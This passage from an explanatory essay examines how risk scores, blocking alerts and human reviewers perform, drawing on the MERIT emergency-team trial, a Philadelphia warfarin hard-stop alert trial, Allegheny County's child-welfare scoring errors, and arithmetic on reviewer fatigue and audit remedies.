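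Cochrane's *Checklists and specialist teams to recognise and manage sick people in hospital* (2021) relies on four randomized trials with 455,226 patients. It concludes from low-certainty evidence that specialist teams may make little or no difference to deaths. *Failure To Rescue*, a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, covers studies published from 2018 to mid-2023. It concludes that the teams may greatly reduce deaths and cardiac arrests, but it also rates its evidence as weak and found no randomized trials that met its criteria.

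Before-and-after studies are easy to misread when care is improving anyway. In MERIT, cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell from the starting period across both groups of hospitals combined. Without a comparison group, researchers could have credited the teams with all of that improvement. A small reduction in deaths is plausible, but the randomized evidence doesn't establish it.

MERIT's teams may have received too few calls. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* reports that long-term deaths fell at a hospital that prepared for 12 months, compared with MERIT's four, and had 48.7 calls per 1,000 surgical patients, 5.6 times MERIT's rate. But this was one hospital, and Maharaj and colleagues found no significant relationship between the number of calls and mortality across studies.

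### A prescription that the computer blocked

MERIT relied on staff to notice a number and call for help, whereas a computer enforced the review in a trial at two Philadelphia hospitals. The trial concerned the combination of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely when taken with warfarin.

*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) uses "hard stop" to mean an alert that either prevents an action altogether or allows it only if a third party overrides the block. The first kind is a hard limit and the second is a compulsory review. The Philadelphia alert, which its designers called "nearly" hard, was mostly the second kind. A clinician could get past it by phoning the pharmacist or by recording that the antibiotic was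 meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial, which began in August 2006. Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the new alert or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them about the combination. Clinicians gave the desired response if they did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

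| | Blocking alert | Pharmacist's phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts, or orders that would have set one off | 194 | 148 |
| Desired response | 111 (57%) | 20 (14%) |

The pharmacist gave advice in one group and could block the order in the other, so the power to block seems to have mattered more than the warning. The trial didn't compare the block with a pop-up that doctors can click past. Indirect evidence suggests that pop-ups work poorly. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites a finding that clinicians override 49 to 96 percent of drug safety alerts.

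Even with the block, clinicians reordered the drug 43 percent of the time. They complied most in the first three months and steadily less after that, but at the end they still complied more than the other group.

The university's ethics board at first doubted that the trial was ethical, because it was so sure the alert would work that it didn't want to withhold it from the control group. During the trial, one patient got the antibiotic three days late, a critically ill patient never got the preventive dose they needed, and two others got warfarin one and three days late. The researchers found no clot or infection that the delays could have caused, but the board considered the risk serious enough to end the trial early.

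Those four were among only 52 patients whose prescriptions set off the alert, or about 1 in 13. If clinicians in the alert group had complied only as often as those who got phone calls, they would have held back about 26 orders instead of 111. The alert stopped about 85 extra orders, or 21 for each delay. Suppose each delay had a 1 in 4 chance of causing serious harm, which is an invented figure. We would then expect the four delays to cause one serious harm, and the alert would be worthwhile only if more than 1 in 85 of the extra orders it stopped would have caused an equally serious bleed. The break-even risk per patient is higher because many patients had several alerts. The trial didn't measure whether bleeding fell, and Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

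A block works best when waiting does little harm. A company loses little if an empty aircraft spends an hour on the ground, but a delay may seriously harm a patient waiting for an air ambulance. A short delay to an AI release mostly affects the developer, unless users urgently need the model, for example to repair a security flaw. Where delay can hurt someone, the block needs a fast way to get an exception and a reviewer who answers quickly. Under the Philadelphia alert, doctors could phone the pharmacy about urgent antibiotic orders, but those ordering warfarin were told to stop the antibiotic first, which is little help to a patient who needs both.

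### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A block also depends on the score behind it being right. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault showed how staff respond to wrong scores. Call workers there decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, software has given most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. It calculates one score for the likelihood of another report and one for the likelihood that the child will be placed outside the home. If the placement score is 18 or more, the screen labels an investigation "mandatory", but a worker can still decline it with a supervisor's approval.

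Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the software sometimes displayed a score that was too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

The workers paid attention to the software. They investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after its introduction, but the share rose from 58 to 71 percent for reports with a correct placement score of at least 18. They investigated only 66 percent of the reports labelled "mandatory", and 57 percent of those given that label by mistake.

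Workers were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. Later outcomes supported their choices, as more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families in that range.

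The workers may not have noticed that a score was wrong. They had other grounds for concern, because they heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves. This is good evidence for letting reviewers depart from a score when they have independent information. For example, a chief pilot has to check the weather independently to catch a weather hazard that the crew left off the form. Reviewers also need to be able to act on cases below the cut-off, since a worker who could open only high-scoring cases would have missed many of these families.

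But 57 percent is still a high rate of investigation for families with a wrong label, and people sometimes correct errors in one direction more than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences.

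The Allegheny workers also had advantages that many reviewers lack, since they had learned to judge cases before the software existed and had time to look at the records. Earlier research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that time pressure and complex tasks make people rely too much on a computer's advice. A manager called at two in the morning may therefore do worse than the Allegheny workers did.

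### Reviewer fatigue

Even a well-informed reviewer may stop looking carefully if almost every flagged case turns out to be safe. Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous, and a threshold catches 90 percent of the dangerous cases while flagging 5 percent of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 cases, it flags 90 dangerous and 4,995 safe ones, so about 1 flagged case in 56 is dangerous. A reviewer who sees five flagged cases a week will see a dangerous one about every 11 weeks. The chance that the first 50 are all safe is 41 percent, and 50 safe cases are enough to form a habit of approving everything. A perfect reviewer would also approve 98 percent of flagged cases, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness.

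If reviewers pay less attention as false alarms increase, a more sensitive threshold can do more harm than good. In the table, the lower cut-off flags almost every dangerous case, but also 20 percent of the safe ones. The figures for the reviewer's attention are invented.

| Per 100,000 cases | Original cut-off | Lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Safe cases flagged | 4,995 | 19,980 |
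| Flagged cases for each dangerous one | 56 | 205 |
| Share of flagged dangers the reviewer spots | 80% | 60% |
| Dangerous cases stopped | 72 | 59 |

Reducing false alarms raises the share of flagged cases that are dangerous much more than catching the last few dangerous cases does. If the original threshold flagged 2.5 percent of safe cases instead of 5, about 1 flagged case in 29 would be dangerous. If it still flagged 5 percent of safe cases but caught every dangerous one, the figure would be 1 in 51.

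Seeing an alert too often can't be the only reason people stop complying with it. In the Philadelphia trial, the 55 clinicians who set off the blocking alert saw it an average of only three or four times each, yet its effect still faded. They may have been tired of other alerts, or they may have learned that the pharmacist would usually agree.

### Remedies

There is no good evidence that any of the usual remedies prevents harm, but there is evidence that some of them change what people do.

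| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic scoring | People skip the form or leave out hazards | Allegheny workers changed which cases they investigated | One fault can corrupt many scores |
| Scores that expire | Conditions change after scoring | Crash reports | Repeating the form may become a formality |
| An outside reviewer | The reviewer wants the action to go ahead | Philadelphia trial, if the reviewer can block | Delay |
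| Logged overrides | People go ahead without a good reason | Meta's trial, together with other changes | People can enter any reason |
| Random audits | Nobody knows how accurate the scores are | No trial of their effect on harm | They rarely find a rare danger |

Automatic scoring and expiry work well together, because a computer can recalculate a score without anyone filling in another form. This matters in hospitals, where, according to Maharaj and colleagues, patients often show signs of trouble for about six hours before a cardiac arrest, but ward staff are unlikely to measure vital signs more than five times a day. Five evenly spaced readings would be nearly five hours apart, about as long as Orbic Air's form had been out of date. In the worst case, staff would have little more than an hour to act. Where the score depends on something only a person can judge, such as a pilot's tiredness,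 the software can at least reject an old answer.

An outside reviewer has less reason to approve a risky case, but independence alone may achieve little. The Philadelphia pharmacists were outside the prescribing team in both groups, and clinicians mostly ignored them when they could only advise. Survival Flight's control specialist had the power to hold the flight, but he released it without a worksheet. An outside reviewer therefore needs both the authority to stop a case and a system that won't let the case proceed without a decision.

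Logging overrides is easy, and people don't necessarily abuse the option to give a reason. In the Philadelphia trial, clinicians used the pneumonia exception for only seven alerts. Few programmers dismissed the warning in Meta's trial, but they also had an extra reviewer, so the effect of having to give a reason is unknown. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research in which people relied less blindly on a computer when they had to answer for their decisions.

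Random audits are better for checking forms than for finding dangerous cases that the threshold missed. In the example above, the threshold leaves 94,915 cases unflagged, and 10 of them are dangerous. An auditor who picked 1,000 of those cases at random would have about a 1 in 10 chance of finding a dangerous one. But if 5 percent of the forms left out a hazard, the same audit would find about 50 of them, enough to show which hazards people leave out and whether the omissions cluster just below the cut-off.
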